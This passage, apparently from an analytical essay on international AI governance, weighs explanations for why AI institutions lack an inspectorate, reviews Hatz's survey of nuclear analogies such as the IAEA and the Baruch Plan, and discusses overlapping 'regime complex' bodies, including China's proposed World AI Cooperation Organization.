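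Urgency can also make governments bolder. According to Hatz, Zaidi and Dafoe describe 1944 to 1951 as a period when proposals that would normally have looked naive received serious consideration. Chesterman cites the Montreal Protocol, a binding treaty that protects the ozone layer, as evidence that governments can sometimes act swiftly.

If governments left out a rule because of deadlines, they would probably add it when they had more time. This explanation would look weak if the rule were still missing after several years and several meetings.

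### Where the explanations predict the same outcome

All six explanations predict that AI would have no international inspectorate, so the lack of one doesn't favour any of them over the others. They predict it because inspectors intrude on sovereignty, no existing organisation was ready to inspect AI, software is harder to count than uranium, experts disagree about the danger, the American government rejects international oversight, and an agency would take years to build.

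The choice of voluntary codes does little to show whether precedents were adopted to protect sovereignty or to suit powerful states. The United States is home to many of the leading developers and is unusually reluctant to accept outside control, so a voluntary code does both. Separating the two explanations would require a case where the strongest states wanted binding rules, at least for others. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was such a case, because it exempts the five recognised nuclear powers from its inspection duties. None of the new AI institutions has a comparable rule.

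The availability of an existing organisation and the need for speed are also hard to separate as explanations. The OECD already had staff and a method when the G7 needed a monitor, so it was both the obvious choice and the fastest. A case where the existing organisation was slower than a new one would better distinguish the two explanations.

### What the nuclear analogy offers besides a design

All six explanations treat a precedent as a design that governments accept or reject. Hatz shows that scholars also use nuclear history in other ways.

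Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work that combined AI with terms such as "arms control", "CERN" and "IAEA", and then followed up the references. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz excluded works that did not engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only wanted to extend existing agreements to particular uses of AI. That left 43 works, in four areas:

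- **Early development.** These works study how scientists and governments first tried to control nuclear technology. Ord, for example, notes that Soviet spies got past the secrecy of the wartime bomb project, and warns against leaving AI safety research until just before powerful systems arrive.
- **International security.** Hendrycks and colleagues adapt nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure discourages any one state from seeking dominance.
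- **International institutions and agreements.** The IAEA is a frequent model here, though most of the analyses also stress its limits.
- **Domestic safety rules.** Some works would make developers prove that risks are below a set level, as nuclear operators must. Others draw on the law of liability for nuclear accidents.

Hatz concludes that the nuclear analogy can be valuable even where a nuclear design would not work for AI. It can provide concepts, for example. Stafford and colleagues combined arms race theory with models of patent competition and found that spending on safety can increase risk if it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner.

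Precedents are also used as warnings. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will reject a scheme that locks in one country's lead. Differences between nuclear technology and AI can be useful for this purpose, because they can reveal in advance that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

The analogy can also make radical ideas politically acceptable to discuss. The Atomic Development Authority was a serious official proposal in 1946, so a similar monopoly over AI is harder to dismiss as absurd. Emery-Xu and colleagues openly revive that plan.

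Hatz's selection rules probably favoured writers who find the comparison useful, because a short article that simply rejects it would not have qualified. The review also covers researchers rather than governments, so it cannot show whether talk of an IAEA for AI made ministers more willing to accept something smaller, such as a testing institute. Such an influence would be real but would not appear in the institute's rules.

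### Several overlapping bodies

Another group of scholars doubts that governments will settle on one model. In 2004 Raustiala and Victor used the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions that govern the same subject with none in charge. Their example was plant genetic resources. In March 2024 Klein and Patrick's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, predicted the same for AI. They expected different states to join different bodies. Scholefield and colleagues report that Klein and Patrick thought progress would at first consist of non-binding agreements and declarations, which might lead to firmer ones.

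Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg later coded more than a hundred AI governance institutions and, according to Guey and colleagues, found no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe and little division of labour. Overlap lets organisations experiment and learn from one another. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* defends it on similar grounds and calls attempts to consolidate AI governance premature. But if organisations mostly do the same things, governments pay for duplication and may still leave important work undone.

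A lack of money may be a simpler reason why there is no central agency. The UN's advisers had already noticed that governments had little interest in an expensive one, and Chesterman, their principal researcher, writes that there was "even less money" at the UN summit of September 2024.

Overlap can also be deliberate. Morse and Keohane use the term "competitive regime creation" for cases where dissatisfied states build a new institution to challenge the rules of an existing one. Guey and colleagues apply this to China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. They compared 15 AI institutions and agreements and found no existing multilateral body that focused on development and was open to every state without a test of shared values. The Chinese proposal would have all three features, but it scored only one out of five for organisation because it did not yet have a secretariat, budget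 or voting rules. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the team has not tested whether others would score the institutions the same way.
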